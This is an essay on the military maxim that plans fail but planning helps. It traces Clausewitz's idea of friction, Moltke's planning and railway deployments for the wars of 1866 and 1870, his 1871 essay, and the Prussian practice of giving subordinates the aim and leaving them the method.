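# Plans fail, planning helps: the military maxim from Moltke to the AI critical period

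## The maxim and Clausewitz's account of why plans break

"No plan survives contact with the enemy" is a military maxim about the limits of foresight in war. It is a popular shortening of a sentence by Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian field marshal who directed the wars of 1866 and 1870. In his 1871 essay *On Strategy*, Moltke made the more careful claim that no plan of operations reaches "with any certainty" past the first meeting with the enemy's main force. People often pair his sentence with a remark by Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 and later became US president: "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." The Eisenhower Library dates the remark to a speech of 14 November 1957, in which Eisenhower credited it to something he had heard in the Army long before.

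Together, the two sentences claim that a detailed prediction of how a fight will go stops being reliable soon after the fight begins, and that making the prediction is still worthwhile. The second claim does not follow from the first. If plans fail, an army could just as reasonably conclude that it should plan less and spend the time on training. More examples of failed plans would not support the second claim. It needs evidence that planning produced something that was still useful once events had departed from the plan, and that the army could not have got as easily in another way.

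Carl von Clausewitz had a theory for the first claim before Moltke wrote his essay. In *On War*, chiefly in the third to seventh chapters of Book One, he tried to explain why things that look easy on paper turn out to be hard in the field. He was a Prussian officer who first saw fighting as a boy in 1793. According to *The Reality of War* (Murray, 1914), a British companion to the book, the French captured him after the Prussian collapse of 1806, he was on the Russian side in Napoleon's campaign of 1812, and he was chief of staff to a Prussian corps in the Waterloo campaign of 1815. He wrote mostly while directing the military school in Berlin, sealed up his work unfinished, and died of cholera in 1831. His widow published the papers from 1832. His theory is therefore a practitioner's generalisation, based on long experience rather than measurement.

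### Plans, orders, staffs and levels of war

A plan is a written scheme of who does what, where and when, and someone draws it up before the event. Planning is the work of making plans: gathering facts, calculating, arguing, rehearsing and revising. An order is an instruction that binds whoever receives it. A plan can sit in a safe for years without becoming one. Under the US Army's manual of 2019, *ADP 5-0 The Operations Process*, staffs generally write an operation plan well ahead of time, and it becomes an operation order only when a commander directs its execution at a given time or on a given event. Shorter orders then amend it as the operation goes on. The manual's measure of a good plan is whether it helps a force to act effectively when something unforeseen happens, which is the maxim turned into a standard for staff work. (A standard in a manual is of course an aspiration, and armies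 can fall short of it.)

A staff is the group of officers who do most of this work for a commander. They collect reports, work out routes and supplies, draft orders and track how the units carry them out. A general staff is a permanent body of such officers, trained for this work in peacetime. When war threatens, a country mobilises by calling up and equipping its reservists. It then deploys the mobilised forces by moving them to the places from which the campaign will begin. Much of a deployment usually happens before the enemy can interfere, so it suits detailed calculation better than a battle does.

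Soldiers also distinguish levels of war. Clausewitz recognized two. Tactics is the use of troops in a combat, and strategy is the use of combats for the object of the war. A general makes a strategic choice when he sends a column along one side of a river because he means to fight there, and a tactical one when he decides whether it takes the valley road or the ridge above. Later armies added a middle level, operations, which covers the campaign, a series of movements and battles across a region directed to one strategic aim. (The word is also used loosely for any sizeable military undertaking.) Moltke's "plan of operations" belongs mainly to this middle level, where commanders must use one battle to prepare for the next.

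### Friction, fog and the opponent

Clausewitz introduces friction with the sentence "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult" (J. J. Graham's 1873 translation). Friction is his word for the countless small difficulties that make real war differ from war on paper. His first illustration is a traveller who, towards evening, expects to cover two more stages, the stretches of road between one change of horses and the next. The distance is four or five leagues on the high road, and he expects no difficulty. At the last station but one he finds no horses, or very bad ones. Then the country turns hilly, the roads are poor, the night is dark, and he is glad to reach the next station and take whatever miserable room it has. No one opposed him and no single mishap was remarkable, but his estimate had assumed that nothing would go wrong.

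An army has many more places where this kind of trouble can start. Clausewitz argued that a battalion, a unit of several hundred men or more, always remains a number of individuals, even though in theory it carries out its commander's orders as one body. He added that the least significant of these men can, with bad luck, cause a delay or worse. Friction occurs throughout an army, whereas in a machine it occurs at a few points, where an engineer can allow for it. The friction in an army also combines with chance throughout, and Clausewitz gave the weather as an example. Fog can hide the enemy, keep a battery from firing at the right moment, or stop a report from reaching the general. Rain can make a battalion late by turning a three-hour march into one of perhaps eight hours, and can leave cavalry stuck in heavy ground when it should charge.

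Danger and bodily exertion make all this worse. Clausewitz shows the effect of danger by leading a novice onto a battlefield in stages. The novice first hears the guns, then reaches the hill where the general stands among bursting shells, then meets a brigadier of known bravery who keeps carefully behind a house or a tree, and finally reaches the infantry, where musket balls pass within an inch of his head. Clausewitz thought only a very extraordinary man could still make instant decisions the first time he experienced this. He could also find no fixed rate for exertion, which makes it hard to plan around. Troops may march much farther or much less far than expected, depending on their spirits and on who leads them. A planner has to assume that people think and walk at some normal rate, and battle changes both rates.

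Clausewitz also blamed poor information for the failure of plans. He wrote, figuratively, that three-fourths of the things on which action in war depends lie in "the clouds of great uncertainty". He held that many of the reports a commander receives contradict one another, more are false, and most are doubtful, while fear multiplies the errors. He considered a commander lucky when reports conflict, since that at least makes people look harder. He thought it worse when one false report seems to confirm another, until the commander acts in haste on a completely false picture. Elsewhere he compared planning action in war to working in twilight, where fog or moonshine makes things look unnatural and larger than they are. Later writers drew on such images for the phrase "fog of war", which refers to the uncertainty and falsity of the information on which commanders act.

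The last element is the opponent. Clausewitz compared war to two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other, and insisted that it is always a collision of two living forces, never the action of a force on dead matter. In the chapter on theory, he concluded that this reciprocal action, by its nature, "opposes anything like a regular plan". Unlike a source of friction such as rain, an opponent can deliberately disrupt the march that matters most. The popular form of the maxim blames only the enemy for the failure of plans, but much of Clausewitz's account would hold for an army on manoeuvres with no enemy in the field.

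Clausewitz also described what a commander faces after a surprise, which bears more closely on the value of planning. Sometimes events make the plan worthless and the commander needs a new one, but Clausewitz observed that the facts for it are often missing and there is no time to collect them. More often, the news is bad enough to raise doubts about the plan but not bad enough to overturn it. The commander then knows more than before but is less certain, because the news arrives piecemeal and the commander has to decide again each time whether to follow the plan.

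### Why small failures compound

A sum makes the traveller's trouble plainer, though Clausewitz did none and the figures here are invented. Take a plan with 20 steps. Each has a 95% chance of going as intended, and the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the chances of another. The chance that all 20 go as intended is

0.95 × 0.95 × … (20 times) = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

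or about 36%. Nearly two times in three, something departs from the plan, even though the officer responsible for each step could honestly report that his part was almost sure to work. For a 90% chance of a clean run, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but steps share causes. One storm can delay ten of them, and one false report can mislead every unit that acts on it. In the extreme case, where all 20 steps succeed or fail together, the chance of a clean run rises to 95%, but the other 5% of the time everything fails at once. With independent steps, three or more failures occur only about 8% of the time. An army that prepares for scattered mishaps may therefore be unready for a day when they all happen together.

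Steps also depend on the ones before them. Suppose each step has a 95% chance of success only if all the earlier ones went well. The chance that every step succeeds is still 36%, but after the first failure the later steps have worse odds. If a battalion is late, for example, the attack starts late and the supporting guns fire at the wrong time. An opponent who can see which step the rest depend on will target it, so a step's chance of success also depends on what he does and isn't fixed at 95%.

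The calculation is also too pessimistic because it counts every departure from the plan as a failure, when people can often repair a step that has gone wrong. Even a fallback that works only half the time raises each step's chance of success to 97.5%, and the whole plan's to about 60%. But this depends on the fallback not failing for the same reason as the original step, as it would if rain flooded both the main road and the alternative.

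### Clausewitz's remedies and his doubts about rule-books

Clausewitz wrote that only an army's habituation to war can reduce this friction, and that no general can give his army that at will. He considered peacetime exercises a weak substitute, but far more valuable than most people supposed, provided they include some of the causes of friction so that the separate leaders have to use their judgment. He argued that a soldier who has met a perplexing situation even once is already half acquainted with it. In his example, a young soldier who has never been exhausted on exercise tends to take exhaustion in war for a sign that his commanders have blundered, and he loses heart.

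Clausewitz wanted commanders to have judgment and determination. He used the French term *coup d'oeil*, a glance of the eye, for the ability to quickly recognize a truth that others would see only after long study, if at all. Determination was the courage to act on that truth when the evidence is thin, and it meant facing responsibility more than physical danger. He noticed that some officers show it in a junior post but lose it on promotion, when they begin to see the dangers of a wrong decision. He also wrote that a general who expects friction will not demand precision that friction makes impossible, though one who is overawed by it is no good either. A commander can overcome the obstacles through sheer will, but doing so also wears down the army.

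Because most alarming reports are false, Clausewitz told the commander to stand like a rock and trust his earlier conviction, which "will in the end prove true". This advice is reasonable as a correction for fear but risky as a general rule, because a true warning may look just like a false alarm when it arrives, and a commander following the rule would dismiss both. Clausewitz gave no test for telling them apart beyond experience and good judgment.

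His doubts about rule-books follow from the same view of war. Earlier writers had tried to reduce the conduct of war to one calculable thing, such as superior numbers at the decisive point, the supply of the troops, or even the angle that an army forms with its base, the area from which it draws its supplies. Clausewitz found such studies useful as analysis but rejected the rules that came out of them, because the writers looked for fixed quantities where everything varies, left out courage and fear, and considered only one side's actions. He thought theory should educate a future commander's mind but not direct him on the battlefield, much as a good tutor does not lead his pupil by the hand for life. A commander has no time to look up a formula and apply it half mechanically, as an architect can, so he has to carry the knowledge in himself. Spenser Wilkinson, the Oxford military historian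 whose introduction Murray reprints, explained that the book offers no ready solutions because an officer who is trying to remember a precept is not using his eyes.

Clausewitz did not oppose planning. He expected a commander to be able to calculate exactly how long a column takes to march under different conditions. Strategy, he wrote, "forms the plan of the War". But because the plan rests on conjectures, some of them wrong, and because many details cannot be settled beforehand, the strategist has to go into the field with the army and keep changing the plan there. Clausewitz objected to making strategy in a cabinet far from the troops. This comes close to the maxim's second claim, that planning helps, but he asserted it without showing it. His chapters on friction explain very well why plans break, but contain only scattered remarks on what planners still gain from their work afterwards.

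### Five things that planning might leave behind

Testing the second claim against actual campaigns requires some idea of what to look for. The working list below, which does not come from Clausewitz or any manual, gives five products of planning that an army could still have after its plan fails. A campaign may well show that one of the five was missing or did harm.

1. Resources in place: troops, stores, ships or bridging equipment that exist, and stand somewhere useful, because planners asked for them. Clausewitz has a small case of this. An army sends a detachment to hold a point, and a stronger enemy force makes it give up the attempt. The plan has failed, yet the detachment has drawn the enemy's troops to that point, and away from wherever else they might have been.

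2. Knowledge of ground and limits: how long a march takes, what a road or a harbour can carry, what the enemy is likely to do, and what one's own army cannot do. In the campaign of 1760 Frederick the Great of Prussia tried again and again to get round the flank of the Austrian commander Daun. What Clausewitz admired was that he attempted nothing beyond his means, and that he dared to camp and march almost under the Austrian guns because he had judged Daun's habits and character correctly.

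3. Shared purpose and working relations. People who have argued over a plan know what it was for, and they know whom to ask when it goes wrong. Clausewitz offers little here. The confidence he describes is mostly the confidence of an army in its chief.

4. Prepared alternatives with trigger points, a trigger point being a condition, chosen in advance, that tells people when to switch. If the facts and the time for a new plan are lacking at the moment of need, as Clausewitz said they often are, then it helps to have done some of that work earlier.

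5. Practice in replanning: the skill of making a new plan quickly, which a staff acquires by making and remaking many plans. It is the counterpart, for headquarters, of the exercises that Clausewitz recommended for the troops.

Victory alone is poor evidence for any of these, because an army's strength can decide the outcome however well or badly it planned. The evidence has to show that someone used one of them after the plan failed, and that it would not have been there without the planning. Some of the five also have other sources. A staff may have learned to replan in an earlier war, and anyone can learn the ground from a good map. The drawbacks of planning count too, because it takes time, and stores and troops positioned in advance are hard to move if the fighting happens elsewhere.

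## How the Prussian General Staff planned the wars of 1866 and 1870

Prussia's wars with Austria in 1866 and France in 1870 are a good first test of the list because Moltke planned both and many of his working papers survive. Prussia and Austria fought the first war over which of them would lead the German states. The second ended with those states united in an empire under the Prussian king. Other armies then began copying the Prussian General Staff, often without clearly understanding what its officers did in peacetime.

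*The Operational Leadership of Helmuth von Moltke* (Ohls, 1994) lists gathering information, revising war plans, holding mobilization exercises and educating officers among the staff's duties. Much of the education was rehearsal. In a map exercise, an officer received a map and a description of a situation and had to write the orders. In a war game, two sides did this against each other, and umpires told each side only what its own troops could have seen. On a staff ride, a senior officer took the others across real country and set them problems on the spot. These exercises gave officers a great deal of practice in making plans, though no one expected to carry out the plans they produced.

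The staff was slow to take up railways, and did so because an early attempt to use them had failed. In *Prussian Absorption of U.S. Lessons in the Military Uses of Railroads*, Kelley (2022) recounts that Prussia called up about half a million men in 1850 to deter Austria and tried to send them to the frontier by train without having worked out how. Units lost their equipment, stores piled up at the railheads, and battalions shuttled between stations and found nothing to eat when they arrived. Austria moved its troops by rail at the same time without trouble. From 1859 Prussian soldiers practised getting on and off trains in yearly exercises, and the war ministry required railway companies to fit passenger cars with removable benches. Sending the call-up by telegraph instead of courier cut the notice time from five days to one. In 1864 Moltke set up a railway section to write the timetables.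 In 1866 its head shared control of military traffic with a trade ministry official, whose role was partly to stop the army from demanding the technically impossible.

### Six years of memoranda

In 1896 the German staff published a selection of Moltke's papers on the war with Austria, and Wilkinson used them to trace how the plan developed in *Moltke's Projects for the Campaign of 1866 Against Austria*. More than twenty of the papers are memoranda that Moltke wrote to clarify his own thinking. His colleagues recalled that he rewrote an argument repeatedly until he was satisfied with it.

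The first dates from the spring of 1860 and begins with politics, because the number of army corps free to fight Austria depended on which other countries joined the war. A corps was a force of about 30,000 men with its own guns and cavalry. Moltke remarked that no human intelligence could trace such events in advance, but he still made assumptions. He expected a general European war, with France attacking on the Rhine and Russia helping Prussia too late to matter. That left seven of Prussia's nine corps to fight Austria. He assumed that the Austrians would gather in Bohemia, now the western part of the Czech Republic, and march on Berlin, only 94 miles from the frontier. Moltke proposed to assemble six corps near the river Elbe, to the west of the Austrian route, and strike the invaders in the flank, because an army in front of Berlin would lose the city if it lost the battle. If the flank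 attack failed, the army could retreat across the river under the protection of its fortresses. The seventh corps would cover Silesia, the Prussian province north-east of Bohemia.

Hardly any of this happened. France stayed out of the war, and no Austrian army marched on Berlin. Moltke had kept revising the plan as politics changed. In June 1862, when a quarrel over Hesse threatened to bring in France, he allotted four corps to the west and five to Austria. In the winter of 1865–66 he assumed that France would at least stay out at first, and raised the force against Austria to eight corps. By the end of March he was considering using all nine.

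On 22 February 1866 Moltke also wrote that Prussia should mobilize once it had conclusive evidence that Austria had begun to do so, in particular large purchases of horses and the transport of reservists to Italy. Until then, he thought, Prussia could wait. This was an early trigger point, and Moltke followed it. By 30 March he was arguing that Prussia should not delay mobilization another day, but the decision belonged to the king.

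### The memorandum of 2 April 1866

The argument for haste was based on how long it took to move troops by rail. Moving one corps along one line took nine to twelve days, almost regardless of distance, because feeding so many trains on to the track took most of the time. The number of lines therefore mattered more than the speed of the trains. Two corps needed eighteen to twenty-four days if they shared a line, and half that if they used separate lines.

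In *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria*, Moltke counted five railway lines that Prussia could use to essentially concentrate its army on the Saxon and Bohemian border in 25 days. Austria had only one line into Bohemia and would need 45 days to assemble 200,000 men there, not counting the troops already in place. He then calculated the position on the 31st day. Four Prussian corps, over 100,000 men, would reach Dresden, the Saxon capital, and meet at most 74,000. The other five corps, over 150,000 men, would face no more than 100,000. Prussia would thus have the advantage on both fronts, with a total of about 250,000 men against 174,000.

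Bavaria's army of about 40,000 hardly worried Moltke, who expected it to hang back and join the winner. But if Bavaria lent Austria its railway from Regensburg towards Prague, the Austrians could concentrate their army about 15 days sooner. They could then have 182,000 men from Hungary, Austria and Galicia on the 31st day. Another 50,000 to reinforce the troops on the spot and 24,000 conscripts and Saxons, less 16,000 for garrisons, would bring the total to 240,000. That would cut the Prussian margin from roughly 76,000 men to 10,000, so the railway was worth more to Austria than the whole Bavarian army. Moltke left open whether money or politics would keep Austria from raising such a force, because he could use only known quantities in a military calculation.

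The next day he sent the war minister, Albrecht von Roon, and the king a timetable for the case in which both sides began to mobilize at once:

| Day | Austrians and Saxons | Prussians |
|---|---|---|
| 14th | 74,000 | 33,000 |
| 18th | 117,000 | 143,000 |
| 25th | 159,000 | 285,000 |
| 28th | 179,000 | 285,000 |
| 42nd | 239,000 | 285,000 |

Prussia's chances lay between the 18th and the 42nd day, and every day that Austria armed alone shortened that period by a day. According to Wilkinson, the letter frightened the king, and Roon begged Moltke to write something reassuring. Moltke answered that the number of troops mattered less than when each side could use them.

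Moltke went on redrafting through April. On the 12th he asked himself what was the worst the Austrians could do against Breslau, the Silesian capital, and decided to shift two corps towards Silesia. By the 20th his draft had five corps assembling there and two in Lusatia, the country to the west around Görlitz, where the winter scheme had put most of the army. The final scheme seems to have differed more from the 1860 one than Wilkinson allowed. He considered it only a modification, but the main force had moved from one end of the front to the other, and the purpose had changed from shielding Berlin to attacking. Moltke kept his decision to use nearly the whole army against Austria, and he kept adding to his calculations of how many men each side could have at a given place, and how soon.

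### Mobilization by instalments

King William still hoped to avoid war and let the mobilization orders go out only piecemeal, between 3 and 12 May, when Austria's preparations were far advanced. Moltke had warned on 2 May that a delay until the 10th would rule out the planned offensive from Silesia, because he would no longer be able to assemble a force there equal to the Austrians.

The railway work itself went well. Kelley reports that from 16 May to 5 June the trains carried 197,000 men, 55,000 horses and 5,300 wagons to the assembly areas. The contrast with 1850 comes close to showing the same army with and without preparation, although locomotives and the rail network had also improved since then.

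But the five lines ended at scattered places along a curve of some 250 miles. Wilkinson's *The Brain of an Army*, an account of the General Staff first published in 1890, gives mostly practical reasons for not gathering the whole army at one point. Only one through line led to Upper Silesia and two to Görlitz, so assembling at either place would have taken far too long. Neither district could feed a large army for more than a few days, and the troops might have had to wait for weeks because the king was still negotiating. The shortest way to bring the corps together led inward across Saxony and Bohemia, which they could not enter before a declaration of war, so they marched along the curve instead.

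On 11 June the staff learned that six of the seven Austrian corps meant to fight Prussia were in Moravia, well to the east of their supposed position in Bohemia. They might be about to invade Silesia, so within about eight days the Prussian Second Army moved south-east to meet them and the First Army followed eastward. War began midway through these movements, and a third force, the Army of the Elbe, occupied Saxony. On 22 June, with no Austrian invasion in sight, Moltke telegraphed orders for the armies to enter Bohemia and try to unite towards Gitschin. By Kelley's figures the Army of the Elbe had 46,000 men, the First Army 93,000 and the Second 115,000, and mountains lay between them and their meeting point.

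### Königgrätz

The armies soon departed from the plan. On 27 June the First Army, which was supposed to hurry and draw the Austrians away from the Second, spent the day building bridges and closing up while the Second fought its way out of the mountain passes at Nachod and Trautenau. In *The Campaign of Königgrätz* (1899), the American officer Wagner blames the First Army's commander, Prince Frederick Charles, for the delay. He suspects that the Prussian official history passed over it because the prince was the king's nephew. At Trautenau the leading division commander, a General von Clausewitz (not the theorist), had orders to halt short of the town and rest for two hours. He did so, although the town and the heights above it were unoccupied. The Austrians took them, and by evening the Prussian corps was back where it had started.

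The armies also lost the telegraph once they crossed the frontier, as Kelley notes. Moltke moved his headquarters forward to Gitschin without it, so mounted couriers now carried orders. On the afternoon of 2 July, nobody at headquarters knew exactly where the Austrian army was. The staff supposed the Austrians were behind the Elbe, ordered both Prussian armies to rest on the 3rd, and sent officers to study how to get around their position.

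That evening Frederick Charles's patrols found large Austrian camps on the near side of the river, along a brook called the Bistritz. He decided to attack at daybreak and asked the Crown Prince, who commanded the Second Army, to send one or more corps to distract the enemy. Frederick Charles's chief of staff reached Gitschin at 11 p.m. and woke Moltke, who concluded that the whole Second Army should march against the Austrian right flank. The king agreed from his bed, and by midnight a note cancelling the afternoon's orders was on its way. It reached the Crown Prince's headquarters at four in the morning. At five the Crown Prince's chief of staff issued orders, about twenty lines long, for 115,000 men to march.

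The note was wrong on one point, since Moltke expected the Austrians to attack but their entire army had taken up a strong defensive position. His order suited either case, and Wilkinson reports that Moltke had told the king so. The First Army could do little more than hold on through the morning until the Second Army arrived on the Austrian flank and captured Chlum, the village on which the Austrian position depended. By Wagner's count, the Austrians lost about 44,000 men, nearly half of them as prisoners, and the Prussians lost about 9,200. An armistice followed within the month.

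The two sides were almost equal, with around 220,000 Prussians against 215,000 Austrians. Wilkinson therefore argued that the battle was only a "make-shift", and that Moltke would have won a far more crushing victory if the king had acted in early April. The timetable of 3 April supports him on numbers, but it is uncertain whether that numerical advantage would have lasted through two months of campaigning. Wilkinson thought Moltke clearer-sighted than Bismarck and was not inclined to question it.

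### Was the separated advance reckless?

Some critics, including O'Connor Morris, thought that Moltke had been lucky. Morris wrote in 1889 that Moltke had tried to unite widely divided armies within striking distance of a concentrated enemy. The criticism has a sound basis. An army between two enemy armies has "interior lines", which means that it can hold off one with a small force, beat the other with the rest, and then turn on the first. Ludwig von Benedek, the Austrian commander, had that opportunity in the last week of June 1866.

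Wilkinson replied that the Austrians were spread over as wide an area as the Prussians on 22 June, and asked what else Moltke could have done with the railways and the king he had. Wagner added that if the whole army had used a single set of mountain roads, its columns would have been too long to deploy. He also quoted Moltke's own answer, that interior lines help a commander only if he has room to march against one enemy for several days before the other can reach him. As the two enemies close in, the same central position leaves him open to attack in front and flank at once. Benedek still had that room around 26 June, but by 3 July he was under attack from both directions.

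This explains why the plan could work, but it doesn't show that the plan was safe. Wagner called Moltke's strategy perfect partly because the telegraph would keep the armies acting together, but the telegraph failed. He also described how Benedek might have won by using two well-entrenched corps to block the passes against the Second Army while about 200,000 men attacked Frederick Charles's 130,000. Moltke also had some choice despite the geography. Wilkinson conceded that on 22 June the First Army could have kept marching towards the Second through Prussian territory, which he called a safe course, but Moltke chose the shorter and riskier one. Wilkinson held that success had abundantly justified this choice, but a poor gamble could also have succeeded against an opponent as slow as Benedek.

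### The deployment of 1870 and the march to Sedan

The political problem was much simpler against France. Prussia had one enemy, the south German states were now allies, and the king had no reason to hesitate. Wilkinson notes that even on the least favourable assumption, the staff could count on opening the campaign with 330,000 men against 250,000. The staff had the timetables ready when mobilization began in mid-July. Six railway lines served the Prussian forces and three more served the southern allies, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, and nearly 400,000 men reached the border in 18 days, two fewer than Moltke had allowed. He sent the soldiers first and their supplies afterwards.

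The French tried to mobilize and deploy at the same time. Regiments left for the frontier below strength, while their reservists travelled to distant depots for equipment and then tried to find their regiments. On 11 July Napoleon III believed he could have 400,000 men ready within two weeks. He fell far short of that number, and the advance he had hoped to make into Germany got no further than the border town of Saarbrücken.

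Moltke's plan for the first battle failed only a few days after the emperor's. He wanted two armies to hold the French along the river Saar while a third attacked their flank from the south. On 6 August a division commander in the First Army mistook a whole French corps on the heights of Spicheren for a rearguard and attacked it, and neighbouring units marched to the sound of the guns to rescue him. On the same day, at Wörth in Alsace, an advance guard's probing grew into a full battle that the Crown Prince had meant to postpone. The Germans won both battles, but the French on the Saar retreated before Moltke could attack their flank. On 14 August another subordinate started the fighting outside Metz, again without orders. Moltke accepted such surprises and took advantage of them, in keeping with his belief that a commander should set the aim and leave the method to his subordinates. By the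 evening of 18 August he had trapped the main French army against the fortress of Metz.

Two German armies then set off west towards Châlons and Paris. Meanwhile, a second French army under Marshal MacMahon, accompanied by Napoleon III, was marching to relieve Metz by a roundabout northern route. On 25 August, cavalry reports and newspaper stories suggested this move but didn't confirm it. Moltke had already drafted a table of marches in case the reports were true, and that night he began turning the armies right, through the Argonne forest. Redirecting some 200,000 men and their wagons could have caused the kind of tangle the army had suffered in 1850, but within a week the Germans had surrounded MacMahon at Sedan, near the Belgian border. Ohls recounts that a French general compared the position to a chamber pot the night before the battle, and that Napoleon III surrendered his sword in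 a letter dated 1 September.

### Which parts of the planning the armies used

In both wars Moltke gave up the parts of the plan that depended on what the enemy would do. In 1866 he dropped the flank attack from the Elbe and the early offensive from Silesia before the fighting began, and in 1870 he dropped the battle on the Saar a few days into the fighting. The parts that depended on his own side's capacities held up far better. His troops reached the frontier sooner than their opponents expected because the staff knew what each railway could carry. The early arrival and the knowledge of the railways are the first and second items on the list of what planning can leave behind.

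The evidence that preparing alternatives helped is good but less direct. Moltke had spent April working through an Austrian attack on Silesia, so the report of 11 June described a problem he had already studied, though no document shows him using the earlier papers. The march table of 25 August 1870 is clearer evidence, because he drew it up for a particular contingency and used it the same night. The value of practice in replanning is clearest in the early hours of 3 July 1866. The idea of bringing two armies against an enemy between them was, as Wilkinson said, no more than military common sense. Turning it into workable orders for several corps in an hour, before dawn, was much harder and required officers who had written such orders many times before.

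Shared purpose was less consistent. Frederick Charles knew what the First Army was supposed to do for the Second, but Moltke still had to repeat the instruction on 29 June.

Supply was the worst-planned part of the 1866 campaign. According to Kelley, one road could supply one corps, but some roads in Bohemia had to serve more than three times as many men. Each army had a railway repair detachment of little more than a hundred men with four wagons, which was too small to move the railheads forward. Officers had tended to look down on supply as clerks' work, and this attitude might have hurt the army in a longer campaign.

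Prussia's success against Austria also had causes other than planning. The Prussian infantry had a breech-loading rifle that fired about four times as fast as the Austrian muzzle-loader. Even at Trautenau, where the Austrians outmanoeuvred the Prussians and drove them off the field, the Prussians lost 1,338 men and the Austrians more than 5,000. Austria also slowed its mobilization by stationing soldiers far from their home provinces because it feared revolts. Benedek had tried to decline the Austrian command, telling his emperor that he was no strategist.

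## Moltke's 1871 essay and the German practice of leaving the method to subordinates

In *On Strategy*, a short essay he wrote in 1871 after both wars, Moltke explained why a staff can rely on its timetables but not on its battle plans. He began by arguing that a government goes to war for its own ends and decides when the war starts and stops, but should leave the operations in between to the soldiers. Their first job is to prepare and assemble the army. Moltke thought a mistake in this first deployment could hardly be corrected during the entire campaign. But he also thought a staff could plan the deployment long beforehand, and that it was bound to produce the intended result if the troops were ready and the transport was in order.

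Operations are harder to plan because the commander soon runs up against an opponent with a will of his own. Being ready first can narrow the opponent's choices, but only fighting can break his will. A large battle also affects morale and numbers so widely that it usually creates a new situation and calls for new decisions. In this context Moltke wrote his famous sentence that a plan of operations does not extend "with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main hostile force" (translated by Daniel Hughes and Harry Bell, as printed on the quotation site WIST). He believed Napoleon meant the same thing when he said he had never had a plan of operations. Moltke thought only a layman sees a campaign as the execution of one idea that the commander worked out in every detail beforehand and followed to the end.

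Moltke concluded that strategy is "a system of expedients" (*Aushilfen*, or makeshifts), but he expected the commander to keep his main aim in view and change only the way of reaching it.

Moltke was more confident about deployment than his own experience justified. The war of 1870 fits his essay well, but the war of 1866 does not. Politics had upset the Prussian deployment that year, and the Prussians still won, though against a slow opponent.

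Moltke in effect separated what a staff should settle in detail from what it should leave open. Koehler, a German officer who wrote a thesis on Moltke at the Canadian Forces College, describes this as a division between preparing a campaign, when the staff considers every detail, and conducting it, when the commander stays flexible. Moltke thought the staff itself had to be prepared in advance, and in 1890 he wrote to Wilkinson that no country can improvise a general staff when war breaks out.

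### How the sentence lost its qualifications

The popular saying is much broader than Moltke's sentence. He was writing about plans of operations, not the deployment, and about a meeting with the enemy's main force, not patrols and skirmishes. He also claimed only that no one could count on the plan after that meeting. The German text, which the site Quotewise reproduces, includes the qualifier *mit einiger Sicherheit*, "with some certainty". Parts of a plan may well survive a battle, but the commander cannot know beforehand which parts.

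It is unclear who first shortened the sentence. The short form was in print by 1963, in a book by the British historian Correlli Barnett. *The Moltke Mirage* (Big Serge, 2022), a pseudonymous blogger's account of the war of 1870, has Moltke quip that no plan survives contact with "the enemy's main body", which keeps his reference to the main force but leaves out his qualification about certainty. The Manila Times (2022) notes that people also credit the saying to Eisenhower and Clausewitz. In *Plans That Survive First Contact*, Garrett (2000), a US Army major, objected that Moltke's sentence was about degrees of certainty. He asked what Moltke, who made plans throughout his career, believed they could achieve.

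The short form of the maxim does not distinguish a railway timetable from a script for the battle, so someone who knows only that form could easily conclude that both are futile. In his history of the war of 1870–71, written in old age, Moltke observed that the first clash makes much of what a commander intended impossible, but also makes possible some things he had no reason to expect, such as the march to Sedan. The short form leaves out these opportunities and so suggests that contact with the enemy only does damage.

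### The instructions of 1869

If nobody can plan past the first battle, someone has to decide what to do next, and in a large army the commander-in-chief is often too far away to do it. The Prussian army had addressed this problem two years before the essay, in its instructions for commanders of divisions and larger formations. According to *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015), junior staff officers drafted the instructions and Moltke heavily revised parts of the text, including the chapter on command. The army reprinted the instructions in 1885 and 1910 with minor changes.

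Under these instructions a commander should order only what is absolutely necessary and should not plan beyond the situations he can foresee. The higher the headquarters, the shorter and more general its orders should be, and each level below adds whatever precision it needs. An officer who loses touch with his superior must try to restore contact and use his own judgment in the meantime, because waiting for orders that nobody can give would be absurd. As a rule, however, an officer is most useful to the whole when he carries out his superior's will.

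The historian Martin Samuels quotes a related German rule that a commander should avoid detailed instructions when circumstances may change before the recipient can act. The commander should instead give his general views on the operation and leave the method open. Such an order, called a directive, states the aim and lets the recipient choose how to achieve it.

The Tactical Notebook, a newsletter on military history, has translated an example from an early twentieth-century German series on giving orders. A regiment attacks with two battalions in front and a third behind, and its commander sees a threat on the left. He should tell the third battalion only to cover the regiment's left flank. If he also tells it to occupy Cherry Hill, the order may be right at that moment, but once the regiment moves forward, the hill no longer protects its flank and he has to send a new order. A battalion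 commander who was given only the purpose can move along with the regiment.

Short orders of this kind can require a lot of staff work. Garrett found a clear case in an army without the Prussian tradition, the American VII Corps in 1944. Its first order for Normandy was long and prescriptive, and by his account it did not work. Its September order for crossing the Meuse in Belgium took two pages. The 9th Infantry Division, which had to turn ninety degrees and attack along a new line, issued its own one-page order four hours before the operation. Garrett explains that both headquarters had spent the previous five days circulating detailed intelligence reports, so they already shared a picture of the situation. The reports listed what the enemy could do and usually did not predict what he would do. Garrett deliberately chose commanders with a record of success, so his study cannot show that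 brief orders caused their success. But it does show that the staffs planned continuously, before there was an order to write, and that three months of fighting together had given them routines that reduced the need for explanation.

### Steinmetz in August 1870

About a year after the instructions were issued, General Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz, the commander of the First Army, showed how the method could fail. Early in August 1870 headquarters told him to assemble his army around Tholey, north of the Saar, and said it intended the First and Second Armies to fight the battle together. Steinmetz instead marched south towards the French at Spicheren, using roads reserved for the Second Army, and cut that army's main body off from its advance units. Big Serge quotes the historian Geoffrey Wawro, who called it ludicrous that the smallest of the three armies had blocked the main one.

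Steinmetz acted as he did because he thought the French were slipping away and somebody had to keep hold of them. Prussian officers also learned to seek contact with the enemy and to march towards the sound of the guns. But headquarters had told him the purpose by mentioning combined action in the order. Stating the purpose works only if the subordinate puts it ahead of the opportunity in front of him, and Steinmetz did not. The 1910 edition of the instructions kept the old rule of marching to the guns for smaller units but required the commanders of larger ones to consider first how their decisions would affect the overall aim.

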